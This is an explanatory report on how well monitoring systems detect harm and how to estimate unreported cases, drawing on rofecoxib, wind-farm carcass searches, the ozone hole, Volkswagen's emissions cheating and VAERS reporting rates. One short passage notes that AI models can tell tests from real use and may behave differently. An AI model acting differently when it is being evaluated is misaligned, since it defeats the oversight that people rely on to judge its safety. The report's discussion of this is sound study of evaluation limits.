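When a 74-year-old with arthritis has a heart attack, the doctor can explain it without suspecting a drug. Spontaneous reporting depends on somebody suspecting the drug, so it is poor at detecting this kind of harm, however many people are affected.

Trial evidence against rofecoxib reached the FDA in June 2000. In the trial, VIGOR, 0.5 per cent of patients on a high dose of the drug had heart attacks, against 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. VIGOR had no placebo group, so the difference could have meant either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck chose the second explanation. The drug's label carried a warning from April 2002, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004 after seeing the APPROVe results. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib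 Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 million people had taken rofecoxib.

David Graham of the FDA's Office of Drug Safety had meanwhile begun a study with Kaiser Permanente, a health-care organisation in California. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005), the published version, covers 8,143 cases of serious heart disease among people who had taken this general type of painkiller. The odds of serious heart disease were 1.59 times as high on rofecoxib as on celecoxib, its main rival, and 3.58 times as high at large doses. Naproxen did not protect against it. Although the cohort contained about 1.4 million people, the high-dose figure is based on ten patients with heart disease and eight without. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is 1.27 to 10.11.

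In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham (2004) told a US Senate committee that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, and that 30 to 40 per cent of these people had probably died. He based this range on the risks found in VIGOR and APPROVe. The preliminary report of his own study gave a figure of nearly 28,000, which he called extremely conservative. The total varies up to fivefold depending on the study used, so the higher range cannot be read as a count, but even 28,000 cases would be a great many for a monitoring system to miss.

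Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, examined how two kinds of monitoring had performed. The World Health Organization keeps a database of suspected side effects from more than 100 countries. Its first report of a heart attack with rofecoxib as the suspected cause arrived in the last quarter of 2003, more than four years after the drug's approval. The reports crossed the researchers' threshold for an alarm a year later, after the drug had been withdrawn. The total eventually reached 2,422. Of these heart attacks, 93 per cent had happened before the withdrawal, but most were reported only after people heard that the drug might be to blame.

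Patadia and colleagues also examined health records from four European countries. These records would have shown a strong association between rofecoxib and heart attacks by the third quarter of 2000, within months of the drug coming into use there. Patients had heart attacks 4.5 times as often while taking the drug as they did otherwise. A computer could have found this association without anyone suspecting the drug, because the records already contained the prescriptions and diagnoses.

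This comparison probably overstates how well the health records could have detected the harm. The method did not correct for other differences between people who took the drug and those who did not, and the estimate later settled at about 2. Real monitoring would also have had to wait six months to a year for the data. Most importantly, the researchers knew which drug and which illness to examine. A regulator checking thousands of drugs against hundreds of illnesses would have faced many false alarms and might not have singled out this drug and illness.

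Moslemzadeh and colleagues tried two more careful methods on the records of British family doctors. They identified 3,218 rofecoxib users who had suffered a heart attack, stroke or heart failure. One method compared these patients with similar users who had suffered none of these events. The other compared each patient's use of the drug just before the event with their own earlier use. The second method showed the harm after two years of sales, and the first after three. The second method's earlier result may be partly an artefact. Prescriptions of a new drug tend to rise after launch, so patients are more likely to be taking it late in the period whether or not it harms them.

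After only one year, the first method gave a rate for current users that was about half the rate for past users. The 95 per cent interval for the ratio ran from 0.06 to 4.33, so the result was also compatible with a fourfold increase in risk.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* recommends matching the monitoring to the harm. Spontaneous reports can reveal rare reactions that doctors readily blame on drugs, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. Health records are better for heart disease, cancer and other illnesses that many people get anyway. An auditor can apply this advice by checking how common the feared illness already is and what would make a doctor suspect the product. For DES, spontaneous reporting would have failed this check for infertility but passed it for the rare cancer, at least in young women.

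### Planting known cases

The most direct way to measure detection is to plant known cases and count how many the system finds. Researchers at wind farms do this with dead birds. They calculate the chance of finding any one bird by multiplying the chances that it lands on searched ground, that it stays there until the next search, and that the searcher sees it.

Huso and colleagues made this calculation for large birds at Foote Creek Rim, a wind farm in Wyoming, for the year from June 2001:

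- **Unsearched ground.** Searchers covered half of the turbines, out to 63 metres from each. Earlier research on where carcasses fall suggested that about 80 per cent would land within that distance. Half of 80 per cent is 40 per cent.
- **Searcher efficiency.** In trials, searchers found 135 of 146 planted birds, or 92 per cent.
- **Scavenging.** Of 83 planted carcasses, 57 per cent were still there after 28 days, the time between searches. Most birds die partway through that interval and do not have to last all of it. On average, a carcass had a 90 per cent chance of remaining until the next search.

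Huso and colleagues give the product as 0.335, or about one in three, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.309 to 0.355. If searchers find no carcasses at that level of detection, the zero-count method with a flat prior gives an upper bound of 7 deaths.

Breaking detection into stages also shows where money would help. Perfect searchers would raise the detection probability only to 0.36, but searching every turbine would double it to 0.67.

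The published interval is probably too narrow. The trials with planted birds took place in 1999 and 2000, before the searches they are supposed to describe, and the 80 per cent is extrapolated from turbines of other sizes. Uncertainty about the searchers and the scavengers could explain the interval's whole width, so the calculation seems to treat the 40 per cent as exact. If only 60 per cent of carcasses landed within 63 metres, detection would fall to about 0.25.

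Planted cases also have to resemble real ones. In *Carcass size and ground substrate drive detection rates*, 27 people and one dog searched for planted birds of 50 species in the New Mexico desert. The people found 49 per cent on average, with individual rates from 25 to 71 per cent, while the dog found 87 per cent. Carcass size affected detection rates, so the 92 per cent from Foote Creek Rim may be far too high for small birds. If searchers there had found only 49 per cent, the detection probability would have been 0.18.

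Tests that use substitute carcasses sometimes make monitoring look worse than it is. According to Hallingstad (2023), most studies have used game birds and other substitutes to estimate how long dead eagles and other raptors remain on the ground, but game birds disappear sooner, so the error is on the cautious side. An operator who chose the test cases could easily make monitoring look better than it is by placing large birds on bare ground, so somebody else should choose them.

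Drug regulators can test a monitoring system on harms they already know about, since they cannot cause side effects on purpose to see whether it detects them. The two retrospective studies of rofecoxib were tests of this kind. But one success with one drug doesn't establish a detection rate. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to test the system on many known harms, including slight ones, and count how many it missed.

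Drug trials have a version of this test. An international expert group wrote FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) for regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States. The guidance defines assay sensitivity as a trial's "ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment". If a new drug performs as well as an established one, both may have worked, or neither may have worked in those patients. Finding a difference shows that a trial could detect one, but researchers who find no difference need other evidence that their trial could have done so.

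The guidance accepts that evidence if similar trials in the past have regularly distinguished effective drugs from ineffective ones, and if the new trial followed their design and was run properly. This is hard to establish for depression, anxiety and several other conditions, because even drugs that work often fail to beat a placebo. Adding a placebo group can solve the problem, because if the established drug beats the placebo, the trial was evidently able to detect an effect.

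Most of the guidance concerns whether drugs work, but it applies the same test to safety. If a trial is meant to show that a drug causes no more harm than a placebo, its organisers have to establish that it could have revealed a difference. Without this rule, a company would benefit from running a poor safety trial. Carelessness usually blurs the difference between the groups, which hurts a company trying to prove that its drug works but helps one trying to prove that its drug is harmless. If many patients stop taking their tablets, for example, a dangerous drug will look more like a placebo.

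### Readings that software sets aside

Systems that collect a lot of data rely on software to pick out probable errors, and a new kind of harm can look like an error. The usual example is the Antarctic ozone hole. In the popular version of the story, NASA's satellite recorded the hole but its software discarded the low readings, and NASA found them only after Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published their own measurements in May 1985.

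The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim kept hearing that NASA's software had deleted low ozone readings, but the colleagues who told him this could not supply any facts, so he asked NASA. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Pukelsheim, 1990) includes the reply from Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team. McPeters wrote that the software never deleted readings but flagged those below 180 Dobson units as possible errors (100 Dobson units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick). He traced the myth to a colleague who had not been directly involved in the processing and had given a wrong answer on a television programme.

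There was a good reason for the limit. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) explains that the software calculated ozone using 21 standard profiles of the atmosphere, which ranged from 200 to 650 units, and could not reliably process anything far outside that range. Before 1983, nobody had reported a reliable measurement below 180.

Processing was running about nine months late, so the team did not reach the data for October 1983 until the middle of 1984. They noticed a sudden rise in the number of flags and suspected the instrument, which was well past its design life, but soon ruled that out. They then compared the satellite's readings with the only Antarctic ground measurements they could get for that month, which came from the South Pole and showed a normal level of about 300 units. The South Pole figures were wrong because the operators had measured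 at the wrong wavelengths, but nobody knew that yet. The British station at Halley Bay had correct figures but did not send its data to the international archive.

New measurements from the South Pole in October 1984 agreed with the satellite data. In December the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference in Prague the following August, and Farman's paper came out in between.

Scientists had earlier chances to make the connection. Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm low ozone at Halley Bay. His letter went to a centre that did not manage the satellite instruments, and there is no record that anyone passed it to the people who did. The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi reported low readings from another Antarctic station in 1984, but his report received little attention.

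Farman remembered NASA's part differently. A reader's comment below *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin, 2017) quotes an interview in which he said that the software was flagging about 70 per cent of the October data and "no-one was looking at it". The summary from December 1984 is good evidence that somebody had looked, but the detailed accounts of what the team did and when come from its own members. Farman also sensibly suggested that the software should have produced a monthly message stating how much data it had set aside.

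The software's flags alerted the team, and the delay came mostly from slow processing, one faulty ground station and measurements that scientists had not shared. Better software would have been enough only if the software had thrown the readings away, as is popularly believed. An auditor should therefore find out how much data the software sets aside in each place and season, who reviews it, and what the reviewers will compare a strange reading with. If they have a single reference and it is wrong, they may dismiss a real alarm.

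### When the monitored party can hide

Unlike a dead bird that a searcher is trying to find, a company can behave differently when it is being monitored. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that kept emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, low in official tests but not in ordinary driving. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of breaking the law with about 482,000 cars from the model years 2009 to 2015. On the road, these cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen then admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

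Planting known cases would not have exposed this. An auditor could have fed a measured quantity of nitrogen oxides into the laboratory's instruments and got the right answer every time. The instruments were accurate, but somebody had deliberately kept the cars from producing their usual emissions during the test. Every official test shared this blind spot and had a close to zero chance of catching the cars, so years of passes added almost no evidence that they were clean.

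Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, and were not looking for fraud. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Official tests had failed to reveal the discrepancy over seven model years. The results were published in May 2014, but the public accusation came 16 months later, after Volkswagen had offered technical explanations and a recall that did not solve the problem.

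An auditor should ask whether the monitored party can tell when it is being tested and whether it gains by passing. If both are true, someone independent needs to collect evidence from ordinary use. A large gap between results in tests and in ordinary use is a warning, whatever the cause.

AI developers have a similar problem, because AI models can often distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. The developer Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through pursuing unintended aims. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of this claim on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that the claim was correct, but it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

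### Turning the audit into a range

An auditor will rarely know any of these probabilities exactly, so the result should be a range. The simplest way to get one is to write a low, central and high value for each stage and multiply down the columns. The table does this for Foote Creek Rim, using the published intervals for searchers and scavenging and assuming that the share of carcasses landing within 63 metres could be as low as 60 per cent.

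| Stage | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of turbines searched | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Carcass lands within 63 metres | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Carcass remains until the next search | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Searcher finds it | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| **Detection probability** | **0.22** | **0.33** | **0.36** |
| 95% bound on deaths if searchers find none | 12 | 7 | 6 |

The low column is pessimistic because the errors are unlikely to all fall in the same direction. This method is useful because anyone can check it and see which stage causes the disagreement. Here the disagreement comes mainly from the 60 per cent figure, so the next study should measure where carcasses land. Another trial of the searchers would hardly narrow the range.

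Monitoring often covers several places or years with different detection probabilities. Huso and colleagues average these probabilities, weighting each place by its expected share of the deaths. Weighting by search effort instead can give a badly wrong average. Suppose searchers divide their time equally between open ground, where they find 60 per cent of carcasses, and forest, where they find 10 per cent. If 80 per cent of the deaths occur in the forest, the overall detection probability is 20 per cent, but weighting by search effort would give 35 per cent.

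Monitoring with a low detection probability needs the most careful audit, because Huso and colleagues found that this is mainly when uncertainty about that probability and the choice of prior affect the upper bound on deaths.

A range of this kind covers measurement error but not the chance that the system cannot detect the harm at all, which the auditor should state separately. For the emissions tests, an accurate entry might have given a detection probability above 0.9 if the manufacturer was not cheating and zero if it was, along with an estimate of how likely cheating was. Averaging the two detection probabilities would have made repeated tests look far more informative than they were, as it did for the additive with ten clean years.

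The auditor also needs a separate range for each harm. In 2000, an auditor could reasonably have given spontaneous reporting a fairly high figure for detecting a rare skin reaction to rofecoxib, but should have given it one close to zero for detecting heart attacks.

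## Estimating harm when few cases are reported

Once a few cases of harm have been reported, an official has to estimate how many others have not. Suppose 100,000 people have taken a new drug and the regulator has received 30 reports of liver damage. There may be 40 cases in all, or 3,000. Leaving the drug on sale could be sensible if there are 40 but very hard to defend if there are 3,000.

### How cases get lost

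Most such reports come through spontaneous reporting, which involves four steps. The patient has to notice that something is wrong and see a doctor. The doctor then has to suspect the drug, decide that the suspicion is worth reporting, and find, fill in and send the form. If half the cases dropped out at each step, only about 6 per cent would reach the regulator, even though no single step would look like a serious failure.

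García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies of why doctors, pharmacists and nurses do not report suspected adverse drug reactions. They sorted the reasons using a list that began in 1976 as the "seven deadly sins" of reporting. Ignorance came up in 86 per cent of the studies. It includes failing to recognise a reaction, not knowing how to report one, and believing that only serious reactions matter. Lethargy, which includes lack of time and forgetting, came up in 85 per cent. Complacency, the belief that only well-tolerated drugs reach the market, came up in 46 per cent, and diffidence, the fear of looking ridiculous for reporting a mere suspicion, in 45 per cent. In 34 per cent of the studies, professionals thought it nearly impossible to tell whether a drug had caused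 a particular reaction.

These are shares of studies. On average, between 27 and 38 per cent of the professionals surveyed gave each of these reasons. The true figures may be higher, because response rates were as low as 16 per cent and none of the studies described the people who did not answer.

Several of these reasons matter most for a harm that nobody knows about yet. A doctor who reports only when sure will report a side effect already on the label but not a new one. A reporting rate measured on familiar reactions therefore probably overestimates how often doctors report unfamiliar ones.

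### From reports to cases

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated how many adverse drug reactions go unreported. In each study, researchers looked intensively for reactions in a group of patients, which made it possible to estimate how many had never reached the local, regional or national reporting system. The studies produced 43 estimates of the under-reporting rate. The median was 94 per cent, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82 to 98 per cent.

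Serious reactions were reported somewhat more often, but not in every setting. In the five of ten general practice studies that gave separate figures, the median under-reporting rate was 95 per cent for all reactions and 80 per cent for the more serious ones. In five of the eight hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was still 95 per cent. Another 19 studies each looked at a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, and their median was 85 per cent.

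If u is the under-reporting rate, each report stands for 1/(1 − u) cases. The table applies this multiplier to the 30 reports of liver damage.

| Under-reporting rate | Multiplier | Cases implied by 30 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 82% (all reactions, lower quartile) | 5.6 | 167 |
| 94% (all reactions, median) | 16.7 | 500 |
| 98% (all reactions, upper quartile) | 50 | 1,500 |
| 80% (serious, general practice) | 5 | 150 |
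| 85% (particular serious reactions) | 6.7 | 200 |
| 95% (serious, hospitals) | 20 | 600 |

When under-reporting is high, small changes in its rate greatly change the multiplier. Going from 94 to 98 per cent triples the estimated number of cases. Chance matters much less. If doctors report exactly 6 per cent of cases on average, 30 reports are compatible with roughly 340 to 710 cases, a far narrower range than the 167 to 1,500 that comes from uncertainty about the reporting rate. The true number could fall outside even the wider range, since about half of the studies found under-reporting rates outside those used to calculate it.

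The multiplier also enlarges errors in the count of reported cases. If 12 of the 30 patients had liver damage from some other cause, the drug caused only 18 of the reported cases, and the estimate at the median reporting rate falls from 500 to 300. If there are no reports, the multiplier gives zero whatever the reporting rate, so that case requires an upper bound instead.

### One system, many reporting rates

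Officials cannot settle on one multiplier for a given system and keep using it. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), shows why. Doctors, manufacturers and the public can report to it any illness that follows a vaccination.

Rosenthal and Chen (1995), in *The reporting sensitivities of two passive surveillance systems for vaccine adverse events*, divided each illness's reporting rate by its rate in controlled studies. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System had received 68 per cent of the cases of paralytic polio caused by the oral polio vaccine, but less than 1 per cent of the rashes that followed the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

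Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020), in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, did the same for two severe conditions, anaphylaxis (a sudden and sometimes fatal allergic reaction) and Guillain-Barré syndrome (a nerve disorder). They took the true rates from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project in which the CDC and several healthcare organisations link vaccinations to patients' medical records. The table combines some of their results with the earlier ones, including a figure for intussusception, a blockage of the bowel.

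| Illness and vaccine | Share of cases reported | Cases implied by 30 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis, 2009 H1N1 pandemic flu | 76% | 39 |
| Paralytic polio, oral polio | 68% | 44 |
| Intussusception, rotavirus | 47% | 64 |
| Anaphylaxis, MMR | 25% | 120 |
| Anaphylaxis, seasonal flu | 13% | 231 |
| Guillain-Barré, seasonal flu 2012–13 | 12% | 250 |
| Rash, MMR | under 1% | over 3,000 |

Severity explains part of the spread in reporting rates, but the same allergic reaction was nearly six times as likely to be reported to VAERS after the pandemic flu vaccine as after the seasonal one. Publicity is a plausible reason. In 2009 health officials put details of VAERS on vaccination cards, and each state appointed someone to promote reporting. The CDC also worked with the American Academy of Neurology to encourage reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome. That effort had a less obvious effect,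 since one analysis found that VAERS received 22 per cent of Guillain-Barré cases after the pandemic vaccine. In another analysis, VAERS received 55 per cent of cases among men in the armed forces and 15 per cent among civilian men of the same ages. Miller and colleagues suggest that military rules on reporting may account for the difference. Reporting rates also varied substantially between states, according to an FDA study described in the National Academies' *Vaccine Safety Forum* (1997).

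Some of these percentages are much less certain than they look. Miller and colleagues put reporting of Guillain-Barré syndrome after a human papillomavirus vaccine at 64 per cent, but they estimated the true rate from a single case in 2.8 million doses. Allowing for chance in that count, the share reported could be anywhere from about 12 to 100 per cent. The VAERS count also included cases that began up to 200 days after vaccination, whereas the medical records covered only 42 days.

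Training changes reporting rates too. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024), a Cochrane review, covers 15 studies of attempts to increase reports of adverse events from drugs other than vaccines. In five studies, staff who attended a teaching session and received a reminder card and a report form sent about three times as many reports as staff who carried on as usual (95 per cent interval 1.53 to 5.90). Reports of unexpected reactions rose nearly fivefold. In one study, adding questions about drug reactions to a hospital discharge form roughly doubled reporting.

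Shalviri and colleagues rate this evidence as low-certainty. All the studies took place in large hospitals in rich countries, and none counted false reports, which may account for some of the increase. García-Abeijon and colleagues add that the effect of training fades. Estimating cases with a fixed multiplier is misleading when the reporting rate changes. If training raises reporting from 6 to 18 per cent, the same 500 cases will produce 90 reports instead of 30. The old multiplier will then give an estimate of 1,500 cases, and the drug will appear three times as dangerous when only doctors' reporting has changed.

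### The claim that VAERS captures 1 per cent

In American politics, the best-known multiplier for unreported harms is 100, from the claim that VAERS receives fewer than 1 per cent of adverse events. The claim comes from *Electronic Support for Public Health–Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (ESP:VAERS)*, Lazarus and Klompas's final report on a project that Harvard Pilgrim Health Care, a health insurer, ran for a federal agency from 2007 to 2010. People usually attribute the claim to a Harvard study.

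The project built software to search the records of a large medical practice in Massachusetts. For 30 days after each vaccination, the software checked for new diagnoses, test results and prescriptions that might indicate a reaction. Across 1.4 million doses of 45 vaccines, it flagged 35,570 "possible reactions", or 2.6 per cent of doses. Doctors were supposed to review the flags and send the convincing ones to VAERS. The researchers planned to compare the results with existing VAERS data but never did, because the CDC was reorganising and their contacts there stopped responding.

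The project therefore did not measure what share of events VAERS receives. The statement that "fewer than 1% of vaccine adverse events are reported" appears without a citation or calculation in a general passage on why reporting needs to improve. It matches what Rosenthal and Chen had found for rashes, though Lazarus and Klompas do not mention them. The same passage gives a higher reporting rate for serious drug reactions (1 to 13 per cent) than for all drug reactions (less than 0.3 per cent).

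In an interview on 13 February 2025, just after becoming US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. cited the claim as a reason to replace the existing monitoring. According to the Public Health Communications Collaborative's *RFK Jr. disparages existing vaccine safety monitoring systems*, one of the study's authors explained that the figure reflects how many reactions are too mild to be worth reporting. The New American, a magazine, described the source as a CDC study which found that VAERS captured less than 1 per cent of vaccine injuries. The Democratic campaign group American Bridge 21st Century reported in *MAHA Report Misrepresented Several Studies to Attack Vaccine Safety* that Kennedy's *Make America Healthy Again* report, published in May 2025, also cited the Harvard Pilgrim document.

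Senator Ron Johnson went further on 9 May 2026, when he multiplied 39,000 reports of deaths after COVID-19 vaccination by 100 and said that there "could be 3.9 million deaths". As IBTimes UK's *Fact Check* (2026) points out, the 39,000 was a worldwide total, the data from Massachusetts predate COVID-19 vaccines by more than a decade, and doctors had to report any death after vaccination, whatever its cause. Reports collected under such a rule include many coincidental deaths, and Johnson's calculation multiplied those by 100 too.

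Researchers can use the Vaccine Safety Datalink to test the claim that only 1 per cent of cases are reported to VAERS. VAERS received 1.6 reports of anaphylaxis per million doses of the 2009 pandemic vaccine. If those were 1 per cent of the cases, the true rate was 160 per million, and the 1.4 million doses in the Datalink should have produced about 228 cases. Researchers found 3. By the same calculation, the Datalink should have had about 222 cases after seasonal flu vaccines and 77 after MMR, but it had 17 and 3. If the claim were true, the medical records must have missed more than nine in ten cases of a severe reaction that usually sends people to a doctor.

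The claim is about right for mild rashes and badly wrong for the severe conditions that researchers have checked. That does not make VAERS a good way to count severe harm. At a reporting rate of 12 or 13 per cent, it misses about seven cases in eight, and nobody has measured the rate for most illnesses. A few reports can be enough to raise an alarm, though not to count cases. In 1999, about ten VAERS reports of intussusception led the CDC to suspend the first rotavirus vaccine.

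### Why counts alone are not enough

If the number of true cases varies randomly around an average of λ, and each case has a probability π of being reported, then the number of reports varies randomly around π × λ. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2019) show in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* that this product can be estimated from the reports alone, but π and λ cannot be estimated separately. An average of 30 reports is equally consistent with 60 cases with 50 per cent reported, 500 cases with 6 per cent reported, or 3,000 cases with 1 per cent reported.

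Ten years of data would give a precise estimate of how common a harm is multiplied by how often doctors report it, but would not distinguish a rare harm that they report well from a common one that they report badly. Trends are ambiguous for the same reason, because a fall in reports can come from a change in either the harm or the reporting. Bello, Mwakalonge and colleagues (2026) note in *Recovering Hidden Wildlife-Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* that recorded collisions with wildlife in North Dakota fell from 3,488 a year to 133 after 2013, when the state stopped requiring reports of crashes in which nobody was hurt. Someone who saw only the counts could have concluded that collisions had fallen by 96 per cent.

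Any estimate of the true number therefore needs information from outside the counts. The methods below differ mainly in where they get it.

### Following up a sample

The most direct method is to check a random sample of the people exposed. Suppose researchers test the livers of 2,000 of the drug's 100,000 users, chosen at random, and find 10 cases. That is 0.5 per cent, which implies 500 cases among all users, so the 30 reports cover 6 per cent of them. Because the sample contains only 10 cases, the 95 per cent range for the total is about 240 to 920. This is narrower than the range of 167 to 1,500 estimated from borrowed reporting rates, and testing four times as many users would roughly halve its width.

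The sample has to be representative, the tests have to be able to detect the harm, and the follow-up has to last long enough for it to appear. The estimate also needs a comparison group. If 2,000 similar people who never took the drug would have had 4 cases, the drug caused only 6 of the 10, and the estimate drops to 300.

The gap between passive and active monitoring can be very large for mild complaints. According to *Neurologic adverse events associated with smallpox vaccination in the United States*, VAERS contained 95 reports of headache from 665,000 people who had received the smallpox vaccine. Researchers who actively followed 526 vaccinated military personnel also found 95, a rate of 18 per cent. If that rate applied to everyone vaccinated, VAERS picked up about one headache in 1,300. But other active studies found headaches in 26 to 43 per cent of people, so active follow-up does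 not give a single true rate either. The rate depends on how long researchers keep asking and what they count.

A similar contrast from Puglia, in Italy, is harder to interpret because it concerns serious illness. *Adverse events following measles-mumps-rubella-varicella vaccine*, a critical commentary on the region's data, reports 40.69 serious events per 1,000 doses under active follow-up and 0.12 under ordinary reporting. An adverse event is any illness after the vaccine, whether or not the vaccine caused it, and small children are often ill. The first rate is more than 300 times the second, which shows how little the ordinary system recorded, but multiplying reported vaccine injuries by 300 would repeat Johnson's mistake.

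### Comparing overlapping lists

When two incomplete lists of cases already exist, their overlap can be used to estimate the total without the expense of following people up. This method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists developed it for counting animals. Suppose hospital records show 50 cases of liver damage among the drug's users, the regulator has reports of 30, and 3 patients are on both lists. The regulator has then received reports of 6 per cent of the hospital cases. If it has received the same share of all cases, the total is 30 / 0.06 = 500. In general, with lists of n₁ and n₂ cases and m cases on both, the estimate is n₁ × n₂ / m.

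The calculation requires that researchers match patients correctly and that both lists cover the same people and period. It also requires that being on one list does not change a case's chance of being on the other. This condition often fails in medicine, because the sickest patients are the most likely both to go to hospital and to prompt a report. If this raised the overlap from 3 to 6, the estimate would fall to 250, half the true number. The estimate can also be too high, for instance if hospital doctors don't report a case because they assume the family doctor already has.

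A small overlap makes the estimate unstable even when the conditions hold. The estimate would rise to 750 cases if one fewer patient appeared on both lists, and fall to 375 if one more did. The method also cannot find cases of a kind that neither list could include, such as liver damage that never causes symptoms, and agreement between the two lists would not reveal this shared blind spot.

The estimate that 47 per cent of intussusception cases reached VAERS came from a 2001 capture-recapture study. If severe cases were more likely to be on both of the lists it compared, the true share was lower.

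### Counting duplicate reports

When several people can report the same problem, even a single list of reports contains information about how readily they do so. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) used this in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* to study complaints to city governments about problems such as fallen trees and damaged streets. The city does not know when a tree fell, and it never hears about some fallen trees. But once one person has reported a tree, the city knows it is there, and the number of further reports shows how often people report a tree of that kind.

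The estimated reporting rate is the number of further reports divided by the total time in which they could have come in. For each tree, that time runs from the first report, which is not counted, until the city inspects the tree or a fixed maximum period ends. Suppose three trees wait 10, 20 and 30 days for inspection after their first reports, and receive 1, 0 and 2 further reports. That is 3 reports in 60 days, or 0.05 a day, so the average wait for a first report is 20 days. If such trees lie in the street for 30 days before someone clears them anyway, the chance that nobody reports one is e^(−1.5), or 22 per cent, so a city that knows of 78 of them can infer that there were about 100.

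Liu and colleagues use duplicate reports of the same problem to estimate how quickly residents report problems to their city. They prove that this is impossible if the city discards the duplicates. They applied the method to New York and Chicago and found that some neighbourhoods report the same kinds of problem three times as fast as others. In New York, richer, denser and better-educated areas reported faster, as did areas with a larger share of white residents. The team also checked its estimates using storms, because the time of the damage is then roughly known.

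The method depends on people reporting independently and at a steady rate. If neighbours do not call because they see that someone already has, there will be too few duplicates, and the city will overestimate the number of unreported trees. If one resident calls five times, the city will underestimate that number, so the team removed repeat calls by the same person from the New York data.

Drug regulators also receive duplicates, for instance when a hospital doctor and a pharmacist report the same patient, and they normally try to delete them. They could count the duplicates first with little extra work. The independence condition would be harder to meet, since a company that passes on a doctor's report has not noticed anything itself. And a harm that no one connects with the drug would produce no reports at all.

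### Modelling many places at once

A regulator may have good information about reporting in one region and only raw counts in the others. Suppose a follow-up study in the north finds that doctors there report 6 per cent of cases, and the south has sent in 10 reports. If southern doctors report at the same rate, the south has about 167 cases. If less training halves their rate, it has about 333. A hierarchical model makes this kind of adjustment for hundreds of places together. It uses some local characteristics to predict how common the harm is and others to predict how well people report it, and it gives a range for each place.

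Stoner and colleagues built a model of under-reporting for tuberculosis in 557 regions of Brazil between 2012 and 2014. They used unemployment, crowding, urbanisation and the indigenous share of the population to predict how much disease there was. They predicted reporting from the share of patients who began treatment within a day, as a sign of how well the local programme worked. World Health Organization studies had estimated that Brazil detected 91, 84 and 87 per cent of its cases in the three years. The team used these estimates to set a prior for the detection rate centred on 88 per cent, and deliberately made it less precise than the original estimates, with a 95 per cent range of about 70 to 96 per cent.

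In regions where few patients started treatment promptly, a case was about two-thirds as likely to be reported as in regions where treatment was most prompt. Nationally, tens of thousands of cases may have gone unreported each year. With these regional results, officials can see where to spend money on better surveillance, which they could not do with a single national multiplier.

The team also tested the model on simulated data with known answers. The ranges were reliable unless the prior was both narrow and far from the truth. Having complete counts for some places reduced the uncertainty more than a narrower prior did. The model could not determine whether a local characteristic affected the disease or the reporting, so researchers have to decide that in advance, and a wrong choice distorts the results. In the drug example, doctors in areas with better training might also prescribe more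 carefully, so training would affect both the harm and how often it is reported.

Tuberculosis in Brazil was a fairly easy case because reporting was already good. The multiplier runs only from about 1.04 to 1.4 across the prior's whole range. For drug reactions, the multiplier's interquartile range alone runs from 5.6 to 50, and modelling cannot make up for knowing so little about the reporting rate.

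### Treating unreported cases as unknown

Two papers from 2026 apply the same idea to individual records. Software that predicts harm usually learns from examples marked "yes" and "no". If researchers mark everything without a report as "no", the software learns to predict reporting instead of harm, and it classifies whatever nobody monitors as safe.

Iwata, Laurmaa and Hisano (2026), in *No Data Is Not No Risk*, tried to predict which companies would be involved in misconduct without assuming that those with no recorded incident were innocent. Of the 297,642 companies in their database, 22,990 had a recorded incident in 2024, and they treated the rest as unlabelled. During training, the software first counts every unlabelled company as safe, then subtracts the error that the hidden offenders among them would be expected to cause. This requires an estimate of the total share of offenders,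 which the team set at 12 per cent using a broader set of data, compared with the 7.7 per cent that had a recorded incident.

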